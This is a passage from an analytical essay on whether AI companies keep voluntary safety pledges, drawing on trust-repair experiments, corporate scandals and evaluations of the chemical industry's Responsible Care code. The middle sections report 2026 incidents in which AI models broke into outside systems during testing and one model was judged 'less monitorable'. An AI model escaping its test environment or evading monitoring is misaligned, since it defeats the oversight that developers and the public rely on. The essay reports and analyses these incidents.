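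The accord offers a cheaper test. Before December 31, 2026, a pollster could ask people how likely each of the six companies is to have hired an external auditor by that date. In January, anyone could compare people's belief in the promise with what the companies did. The results might still be of little use for measuring the effect of trust in leaders, because the leaders' trust scores are close together. Hiring an auditor is also one of the easiest promises in the accord to keep, so people may expect it even of a company they distrust.

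## What scandals and personal gain do to a company's word

In the earlier model, a scandal lowers belief in a pledge only if dishonest leaders are more likely than honest ones to cause it. An accident that could have happened to any careful company should therefore do little damage, while a proven lie should do a lot. Experiments on trust have found roughly this. But outsiders often can't tell an accident from a lie, and a company accused of lying has an incentive to say it made a mistake.

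### Mistakes and lies

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. Her former colleagues had told the recruiter that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, a failure of competence, while others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either took the blame and apologised, or denied the story and put it down to office politics.

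A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average rating of her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. In a pilot study, students who had not yet heard the accusation rated her between 5.1 and 5.3.

| Accusation and response | No ruling | Found guilty | Found innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
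| Mistake, apologised | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Mistake, denied | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Deception, apologised | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Deception, denied | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

Her reputation for honesty stayed about the same when she admitted a mistake, but admitting a deception ruined it. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people interpret a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. Dishonest people often behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching, so good conduct is weak evidence of honesty. But most people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they take one lie as proof of dishonesty.

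This makes a scandal about honesty much harder to recover from. In the earlier example, the scandal was four times as likely under insincere leaders. It cut an observer's belief in the leaders' sincerity from 0.5 to 0.2, and four quiet periods restored that belief. If the observer thinks the scandal is 40 times as likely under insincere leaders, belief falls to about 0.02 and takes eight quiet periods to return above 0.5.

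When nobody could settle the facts, denying a deception worked far better than admitting it. If the board later found the accountant guilty, her false denial did no further harm to her integrity rating, although students became less willing to hire her. Lying about a mistake did much more damage, lowering her rating to that of someone who had cheated on purpose. A company accused of deceiving people therefore has good reason to deny it whether or not it is true, and observers should give the denial little weight. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), which reports two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, found silence a poor response to accusations of either deception or error.

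Failures of integrity are not always harder to repair than failures of competence. Among students who learned that the accountant was guilty and had apologised, those who thought she had cheated were almost as willing to hire her as those who thought she had blundered (4.07 against 4.21). The first group doubted her honesty but still thought she was good at tax. AI companies may benefit from the same leniency, because people can keep using a chatbot even if they distrust its makers.

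The participants were also students judging a stranger for an imaginary job. Kim and colleagues didn't test responses available to a company but not to an applicant, such as dismissing managers or setting up an oversight committee.

### When a good deed backfires

Fuoli et al. describe a violation of integrity as a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain. People who suspect that motive can hold even good conduct against a company. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities*, told 128 students about an invented Belgian cigarette company. Students who knew only about its business rated it 3.27 out of 7. Those who also learned from the company's own advertising that it gave money to fight cancer rated it 2.31. When an independent monitor reported the same gifts, the rating was 3.45, close to that of students who read nothing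 about gifts. When the monitor reported gifts to environmental groups, which had no connection with the harm cigarettes do, the rating rose to 4.38.

Whatever they read about the gifts, the students were almost certain that the company wanted to improve its image (6.55 out of 7), and they didn't object to this self-interest as such. They differed over whether the company also cared about the cause, and this accounted for part of the change in their ratings.

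A third experiment showed that a company can look more sincere when it gives more to charity than it spends on publicizing the gifts. When one group read that the cigarette company had given $2.1 million to cancer charities and spent $18.3 million advertising the donations, its rating fell to 1.63. When the two sums were reversed, its rating rose to 4.17, although the news still came from the company's advertising. Even a maker of nicotine patches, which students liked, lost more than a point when it spent more on publicity than on giving.

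An AI company's safety pledge resembles the cancer advertisement because it concerns harm that the company's own product could do, and people usually hear about it from the company, in a blog post or at a White House ceremony. The experiments suggest that such a pledge could make some people think worse of the company than if it had promised nothing, particularly if it spends more on the announcement than on the promised work.

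Although the students doubted the company's motives, they found the information about the gifts roughly equally believable whoever it came from. This fits the earlier point that people can doubt a company's motives and still expect it to keep a promise.

### A reputation that rivals share

A scandal can also damage competitors, because companies in an industry share a reputation. King, Lenox and Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002, comparing it to a shared pasture that one careless herder can spoil for the rest. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that his firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers".

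Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, and followed the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their market value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent after Bhopal, then fell to close to nothing once the industry had set up Responsible Care.

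The scheme reduced the damage from accidents at member firms, but it protected outsiders as well as members, so outsiders were again free riding. Barnett and King think it worked by giving people information. Members opened their plants to local officials and helped one another respond when something went wrong. The study measured investors' fears, so it can't show whether the plants became safer.

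There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price to track in the summer of 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during testing. OpenAI's case came to light first, and within weeks other AI executives publicly demanded that OpenAI explain what had happened, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). The shared-reputation theory would predict these demands, because a rival can't easily show that its own models are better contained if outsiders know only that an AI model escaped.

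The demand is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that rivals prefer to settle a breach in private. Perhaps companies protect their shared reputation by keeping quiet about a failure until it becomes public, then demanding openness.

The loss of trust extended to safety researchers. In September, after four leading laboratories had endorsed a possible pause in development, Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics distrusted even the outside evaluators, because many of those evaluators had worked for the companies or received free use of their models. METR, which evaluated the OpenAI incident, has financial and personal ties to Anthropic that competitors consider disqualifying.

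### OpenAI's board, exit agreements and outside investments

A scandal is relevant to whether a company will keep a safety pledge only if it involves a broken promise, reveals how executives choose between safety and speed, or makes future breaches harder to detect. Other scandals can damage the company's reputation without making it less likely to keep the pledge.

In OpenAI's best-known scandal, the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The board announced that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no example. The public therefore had no evidence by which to judge the accusation of dishonesty, like the students who had only hearsay about the accountant. Helen Toner gave examples months later, after a new board had taken Altman's side.

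The accusation against Altman matters for pledges because the fourth layer of the White House accord is a committee of independent directors, which can't check much if the chief executive misleads it. If the new board is right about him, this danger is smaller at OpenAI than his critics believe.

The exit agreements that became public in 2024 affected detection more directly, because former employees are among the few people who could reveal that a company had skipped a promised test. In the earlier model, discouraging them from speaking lowers p, the chance that somebody detects a breach, even if the company had no breach to hide. OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision on their shares. Accused of a lack of integrity, he was admitting to inattention, the kind of failure that people forgive most readily after an apology.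 His account may be true, though outsiders can't easily tell. It matters more in practice whether OpenAI's staff are now free to talk, and the leaks of 2026 suggest that at least some are willing to.

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which is unusual for the head of such a valuable company. But he has invested in many other companies, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that several of them did business with OpenAI or were trying to. One was Helion, a nuclear fusion company he then chaired, which was in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, answered that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's rules, and Altman had stayed out of the Helion talks.

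These investments matter mainly for fairness to OpenAI's other owners. They might give Altman a reason to want OpenAI to grow fast and buy more electricity, but that is very different from a reason to skip a safety test. So far, they are relevant to his reputation but not to any pledge.

### How *Musk v. OpenAI* ended

Elon Musk's lawsuit concerned an alleged promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit, not a promise about safety testing. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted up to $150 billion for OpenAI's non-profit foundation, the removal of both men and the break-up of the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI's side argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that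 Musk had known about the plans, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

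The trial evidence most relevant to safety pledges is still Mira Murati's testimony about skipping a safety review. The dispute over the non-profit also shows how hard it is to hold a company to a loosely worded promise. Musk helped found OpenAI and could afford any lawyer he wanted, but after three weeks in court nobody had ruled on what the promise was.

Investors don't seem to have minded the trial much. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when the trial ended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Four months later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its new products must explain much of the rise, which might have been larger without the scandals. But the figures are a reason to doubt that R, the goodwill a company loses in a scandal, is very large among its investors.

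### The warnings inside OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) came out on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. It reports that two employees wrote to top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because they feared that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no further safeguards. 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, adds that staff described Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, as making most of the everyday security decisions.

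OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every report seriously and had channels for raising concerns. He also said the company had slowed some of its work and knew it needed to improve faster. A month earlier, OpenAI had conceded in its own technical report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

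Observers disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in the same article, described a laboratory that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating its rivals than about strengthening its systems. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blamed a "greedy company". The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit first by releasing GPT-6 Astra in September after finding it "less monitorable" than earlier models. However, OpenAI had disclosed that finding itself, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to deceive.

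Meta and Anthropic both blamed their own incidents on a contractor, Irregular, which they said had wrongly given their models access to the internet during tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By that account, the failure was one of competence, and mostly the contractor's. Kim and colleagues compared denial only with an apology that accepted all the blame, so their results don't show how well an explanation like this will work.

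OpenAI can't explain its failure in the same way, because of the emails. Going ahead despite a known danger is a choice, not a failure to notice the danger. The executives may have weighed the warning and honestly concluded that the risk was small. Even so, outsiders can learn more about pledges from this case than from any of the others. The employees had complained about monitoring, which the accord requires as its first layer, both during training and in use. By their account, OpenAI put the release date ahead of safety when the two conflicted.

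The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI broke a written commitment. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", and the company rated the model involved as High for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Whether OpenAI complied depends more on the framework's wording than on anyone's character.

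Reuters reported in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) that some staff had worried about security even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), five sources described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools, and OpenAI answered that it keeps sensitive systems protected. The 2023 White House commitments covered model weights, so lapses of this kind would damage OpenAI's reputation for competence without breaking that promise. In August, OpenAI also denied a newspaper report that it had broken up the team that assesses catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

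### Anthropic's warnings and its share sale

The main charge against Anthropic is that it profits from a danger it warns about. In September 2026 Olson wrote that the company was expected to raise $100 billion from the public at a valuation of $2 trillion, while its staff, including its chief executive, believed its product might destroy humanity. Some critics go further and say the warnings are good for business. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Dario Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules for AI, but noted that they "would be good for his business over the long-term".

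Anthropic's answer, which it has given since 2023, before the share sale, is that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. On that reasoning, the company needs enormous sums of money because it takes the danger seriously. The argument is coherent, but it would justify almost any amount of fundraising, and a company that cared only about money could use it too.

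Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. A founder who owned 1 percent of a company worth $2 trillion would have $20 billion, and would still have $4 billion after donating 80 percent. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of the founders' conduct but doesn't rule it out. It is also another voluntary promise, and the founders can decide when to donate and which causes to support.

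None of this is evidence that Anthropic has broken a safety pledge, but new shareholders could object to an expensive delay, however sincere Amodei is.

### Does getting rich show bad faith?

An executive's personal gain from AI is weak evidence that his safety promises are insincere, because sincere and insincere founders mostly do the same thing. The usual argument is that if he calls AI dangerous and promises to be careful, but stands to make billions by building it quickly, the promise must be a pose. An observer can test this by asking how likely he would be to get rich if he were sincere. Suppose an insincere founder has a 90 percent chance of taking a successful AI company public, and a sincere one, who thinks his company must stay at the frontier to do any good, has an 80 percent chance. Learning that the company went public then lowers an observer's belief in the founder's sincerity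 only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

Evidence that a leader's gain depended on breaking the promise would be much stronger. For example, few people would think a sincere leader as likely as an insincere one to sell his shares the week before his company disclosed a safety failure. None of the accusations against Altman or Amodei described here involves such a gain.

However, personal gain can weaken a pledge even when the leader is sincere. If he owns shares that would lose value during a delay, those shares raise the cost of keeping the pledge, as competition did in the earlier model, and may lead him to break it.

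Owning a large stake can also make a leader more careful, because a disaster would wipe it out. Suppose a founder has $10 billion, all but $100 million of it in his own company's shares. Skipping a safety test would raise the share price by 1.5 percent but add a 1 percent chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. Investors with small stakes in many companies should want the company to skip the test, since on average they gain about half a percent. The founder would probably gain $149 million, which would hardly change his life, but he might lose nearly everything. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to him, and on that assumption the founder should insist on the test.

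The protection weakens once the founder can sell his shares. Under the same assumption, he becomes just willing to skip the test if he moves half of them into other investments. A public share sale therefore has a drawback for safety, because it lets leaders exchange their shares for money they would keep after a disaster. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but the companies' pledges will matter to the public for much longer. The founders' giving pledge doesn't change the calculation much, since it reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. An executive who owns no shares, as Altman said of himself in 2023, has neither the possible gain that tempts a founder to skip the test nor the possible loss that discourages it.

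A stake in the company also gives a founder a financial reason to prevent only the disasters that would ruin it. If a model helped someone make a weapon and nobody traced the attack back to the company, the shares would keep their value. Breaking a promise without causing an accident wouldn't reduce the founder's wealth either, and may increase it. If Amodei is right that the worst accident could kill everybody, his wealth hardly matters, because someone who expects to die in a disaster already has a stronger reason to prevent it.

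## What evaluations of industry self-regulation found

AI companies began making safety promises only recently, and they hold most of the evidence on whether they keep them. Other industries have made similar promises for decades. American chemical manufacturers adopted a shared code, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster. Since 1987, the government has required all but the smallest plants to report how much toxic material they release, and economists have used those reports to test whether companies that signed the code behaved better than companies that didn't.

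### How to evaluate a scheme

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that toxic emissions from the American chemical industry, weighted by the harmfulness of each chemical, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The Responsible Care code began in 1989, but companies that never signed it also cut their emissions, so the code's effect can't be determined from the industry total.

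Comparing members with non-members is better, though it can still mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, report that toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members in the 1990s and by only 2.6 percent a year among non-members. But members' plants also emitted about three times as much of this pollution per employee on average. A dirty plant can often make cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks, that a clean plant made years ago, so members' emissions might have fallen just as quickly without the code.

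This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. Selection can also make a scheme look better than it is because a company that already plans to close its dirtiest plant may join knowing it can keep the promise without doing anything more. It can make a scheme look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling and need help.

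Evaluators compare members of a voluntary scheme with non-members of similar size that make similar products, and follow both groups for several years. Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 tons to 80 while non-members went from 100 to 75. Members could truthfully advertise a 20 percent cut, but there would be no evidence that the scheme caused it.

Even similar companies may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as their managers' plans. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for something that would push a company to join Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, which makes joining cheaper for the whole company. That pressure shouldn't affect Dow's plant in Louisiana except through the company's membership. So if the Louisiana plant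 becomes cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such push to join, Responsible Care is probably the reason. The method fails if Dow's engineers in New Jersey teach their colleagues in Louisiana what they have learned, and they had to assume that this made little difference.

### Distrust as the origin of industry codes

Companies rarely write such codes while the public thinks well of them. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted about seven American trade associations, out of thousands, that had written environmental codes for their members. Most represented industries that citizens and officials considered untrustworthy, unable to control themselves or inherently unsafe. Between 1980 and 1990, favorable opinion of the chemical industry among Americans fell from 30 to 14 percent, and unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. The forestry industry commissioned polls,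 which showed that about 55 percent of people thought it didn't practice sustainable forestry. Its leaders decided that advertising alone wouldn't help and that "credibility can be enhanced only if we have clear behavioral changes".

Nash cites a 1998 study which found that drug side effects kill more than 100,000 Americans a year. Yet drug companies, by contrast, had no plans for a code, because the public already thought fairly well of them. Nash suggests this is because people feel the benefit of a medicine themselves, whereas a chemical usually passes through several factories before it reaches a shop, and the buyer never learns who made it. This explanation doesn't fit AI well, since Americans have grown more distrustful of AI companies even while using chatbots more. Nash's other suggestion, that codes are more likely in industries dominated by a few large firms, fits AI much better.

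Distrust also turned a weak Canadian pledge into a stronger one. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how the Canadian chemical association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. By 1983 about a dozen companies had agreed to sign it. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had been careful enough before an accident. In 1984 a poll showed wide public distrust of the industry, the Bhopal disaster happened, and the association made signing a condition of membership. It later added detailed codes and, from 1994, checks by outsiders.

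The code did less for public trust than the people who wrote it had hoped. In 1999, Canadians still thought the industry did no better than a fair job of minimizing risks to health and the environment. Moffet and colleagues think the program may have stopped the decline in trust, and they report wide agreement that relations with the communities around the plants improved. Dow's Canadian branch had noticed a similar divide in the early 1980s. People within six kilometers of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while everyone further away judged Dow by the industry. Those neighbors could visit the plant and question its managers, but few people can do the same with an AI company.

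### Responsible Care and pollution

The American association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in October 1989. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters from emergency planning to the oversight of customers. Most of it prescribed actions rather than results. The section on pollution called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices.

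Members assessed their own progress every year and their chief executives signed the results, but nobody from outside had to check them. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but never did so in the period King and Lenox studied.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the scheme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of emissions, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, the main ingredient of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each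 plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join, as were large companies, companies in dirtier lines of business, and those with well-known names. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members on the researchers' score.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the scheme began. Other things being equal, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to companies that hadn't signed.

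King and Lenox's study shows fairly clearly that there was no sign of members doing better than non-members, but it does not establish that signing made companies worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The main comparison explained less than 7 percent of the variation in how fast companies improved.

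Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought some of the earlier data were unreliable. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants from the plants' own reports of changes in output, and a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger built a new dataset of 2,735 plants covering 1988 to 2001 and corrected for selection with the method described above.

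The main estimate was that membership raised air pollution per employee by about 5 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The plausible range ran from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. In a few versions of the analysis that estimated the effect separately for different periods, the estimated increase was 7 to 9 percent. These results passed only a loose statistical test, in which a scheme with no effect would produce a result this large about one time in ten. If they are right, joining offset a little more than a year of progress, since pollution per employee was falling by 6 percent a year across the industry.

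Later work by the same two researchers found worse results for the scheme. Using data on 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. The size of the estimated harm varies considerably with the data and method, but none of these estimates shows a clear benefit.

Companies may pollute more after promising to pollute less because regulators assume that members are careful and inspect them less often, or because managers treat membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. King and Lenox add that a shared code can make careful companies harder to tell from careless ones. Without it, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. The White House accord may have the same drawback, since its six signatories have very different histories but now share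 one promise.

### Accidents

Responsible Care has its best result on industrial accidents, the category that includes Bhopal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which compared members with non-members that were similarly likely to join, gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies that the scheme saved $180 million a year.

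The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pollution rules affect a company's decision to join but have no direct effect on accidents at its plants. This is questionable, because rebuilding a process to reduce emissions may also make it less likely to explode. But both methods produced estimates in the same direction, and the result is strong evidence against the view that a code without penalties is worthless.

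The same companies seem to have kept their promise on accidents but neglected the one on pollution. One reason may be that, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggested, plant managers gave priority to the sections of the code most closely related to Bhopal. Companies also had more to gain from preventing accidents. An explosion attracts much more attention than a plant releasing slightly more solvent than it should, and Barnett and King found that it can lower the share prices of other companies in the industry. Members therefore had a reason to press each other on safety.

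If this explanation is right, shared AI pledges should work best against failures that would embarrass the whole industry, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. They should do much less to prevent failures that outsiders never notice, such as engineers cutting a test short.

### Outside certification

The American industry moved toward outside checks slowly. In 1994 its association began offering reviews by a team of industry managers and community representatives, and about half of the members had undergone one by July 2000. According to Nash, the reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

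By 2002, only 25 percent of the code went beyond what regulations required, down from 87 percent in 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and critics wanted independent oversight. After a heated debate among members, the association made certification by an outside body compulsory from 2005. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now promotes the audits with the line "Don't just take our word for it."

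King, who had helped expose the scheme's weakness, thought the reforms were working. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credited the industry with responding constructively to his research and cited his 2005 paper, which found that members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that paper appeared in the year certification became compulsory, too early to measure the effect of certification.

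Two later studies of third-party certification found no benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare, but they would probably have detected a dramatic one.

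This is discouraging for the White House accord, which relies on external auditors. The result could be because auditors look more at procedures than at what happens, as they did in the early reviews. When a group of chemical manufacturers wanted to know whether the distributors of their most hazardous products were safe, they paid for a separate inspection. An ordinary review could show that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the separate inspection described how workers unloaded them. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company has a policy on monitoring its models without finding out whether anyone reads the alerts.

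Certification also came with little threat of punishment from outside the industry. King's essay puts direct penalties first among the conditions for an effective scheme, ahead of impartial checks.

### Schemes with stronger backing

The distributors, who buy chemicals from the manufacturers and resell them, wrote their own code in 1991 and enforced it more strictly. Their association suspended several companies that missed a reporting deadline in 1992, and expelled three in 1995 for refusing to have their policies checked. It later expelled nine more for refusing an inspection of their premises. By April 2000 inspectors had completed more than 120 visits and ordered three companies to repeat the process.

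The distributors were stricter because their customers and suppliers cared. Manufacturers who had signed Responsible Care had to audit the companies that handled their products, and could stop doing business with a careless one. Distributors preferred a single inspection that every supplier would accept to a separate one from each. This evidence covers enforcement but not results, and Nash called for studies of whether the stronger checks led to safer handling.

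Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. They write that it may have succeeded where the chemical industry struggled because the nuclear industry had fewer companies and government regulation limited competition between them. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and once the commission responded by ordering a shutdown.

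INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few companies, almost all of them usually join a scheme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. Nuclear plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island even without INPO, because the accident frightened both operators and regulators. Rees's explanation is plausible, but it is based on one industry.

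Government-run voluntary schemes aren't guaranteed to succeed either. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program invited companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 percent and then by 50 percent. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar non-members. They describe this unfavorable result as consistent with earlier findings on 33/50 in the chemical and metal industries and on ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, in Quebec's paper industry.

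The Canadian version of Responsible Care had outside checks earlier than the American one, and its members reported cutting emissions by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, and emissions of known carcinogens by 72 percent. But Moffet and colleagues attribute these reductions to several causes, including compulsory reporting, government programs and laws against particular chemicals, and they had no similar non-members to compare. Membership also did not guarantee good conduct. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty a court had ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws.

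### Who keeps a promise to police itself

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that, on average, American industrial sites that promised to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators watched them less closely. But the study found strong evidence of improvement only among sites that had mostly obeyed the law before. Sites with worse records showed no such improvement.

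In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) similarly found that companies with a history of breaking rules were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. They concluded that self-regulation can make good use of a company's sense of duty but can't replace enforcement that deters. They also studied what regulators did, and Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, summarizes the result as companies following through more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could help by providing "another set of eyeballs".

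In the earlier model, the chance of detection mattered as much as the size of the penalty. Short and Toffel's result suggests that detection matters more. Managers may respond to an inspector's presence even when the fine is small, because it reminds them of what they promised.

The evaluations also suggest that an easy way to judge a pledge is to look at how the company behaved before making it. This requires an independent record, such as the inspection and violation files that go back years for American factories. The available sources on frontier AI companies are press reports, leaks and the companies' own disclosures, which are much less complete and tend to make the most open companies look worst.

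### Leaders' reputation

The main studies of Responsible Care can't show whether a leader's good reputation predicts that the company will keep its promises, once inspections, penalties and the threat of regulation are taken into account. King and Lenox controlled for each company's size, line of business and fame, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger controlled for these and the kind of neighborhood around each plant. Neither study included anything about the chief executive. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which cancels out any advantage a company gets from having had an honest leader throughout.

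King and Lenox measured something close to a company's reputation by asking business students whether they recognized its name or knew any of its brands. Famous companies were much more likely to sign the code in 1990, but they didn't improve significantly faster afterwards. Being well known is different from being trusted, and a company may be well known because of a disaster. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a prominent company signing a voluntary commitment.

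Interviews provide better evidence that leaders matter. Nash describes a 1995 study of how 16 medium-sized companies used Responsible Care. Some changed little except their paperwork, some used the code mainly for publicity, and others found it valuable for improving their practices. In the most committed companies, senior managers took an active part and spent significant money on the code. Nash concluded that what a company did with the code depended on how strongly its managers were already committed to protecting the environment.

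This partly supports the view that a pledge is only as good as its maker. With no inspectors or penalties, managers who cared did more than managers who didn't. But the researchers learned who cared by visiting the companies and asking, which the public can't do. The chief executive of a company that used the code for publicity signed the same annual form as everyone else. The study also covered only 16 companies, and their managers may have exaggerated their enthusiasm.

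A convincing test would score executives' reputations before their companies made a promise, and compare companies that faced the same inspections, penalties and threat of new laws. The chemical industry had hundreds of companies to compare, but the AI industry's six signatories are far too few.

### How far these industries resemble AI

King and Lenox acknowledged that they were lucky to study one of the most closely measured industries in a country with detailed reporting rules. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, and this applies to AI. A pound of arsenic is the same at every plant, but AI companies don't agree on what counts as a model escaping its test environment, or how to weigh one escape against another. A company that monitors its models well will also find more failures than one that barely looks, so it would appear more dangerous,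 much as careful reporters of emissions may have in 1990.

The number of companies is another difference. Responsible Care had well over a thousand non-members for comparison, while most of the leading American laboratories signed the accord, all on the same afternoon. With so few companies, AI is more like nuclear power. Rees's account suggests that this can be an advantage, since a small group can watch each other closely. But nuclear operators faced little competition, whereas a laboratory that delays a model may lose customers within weeks.

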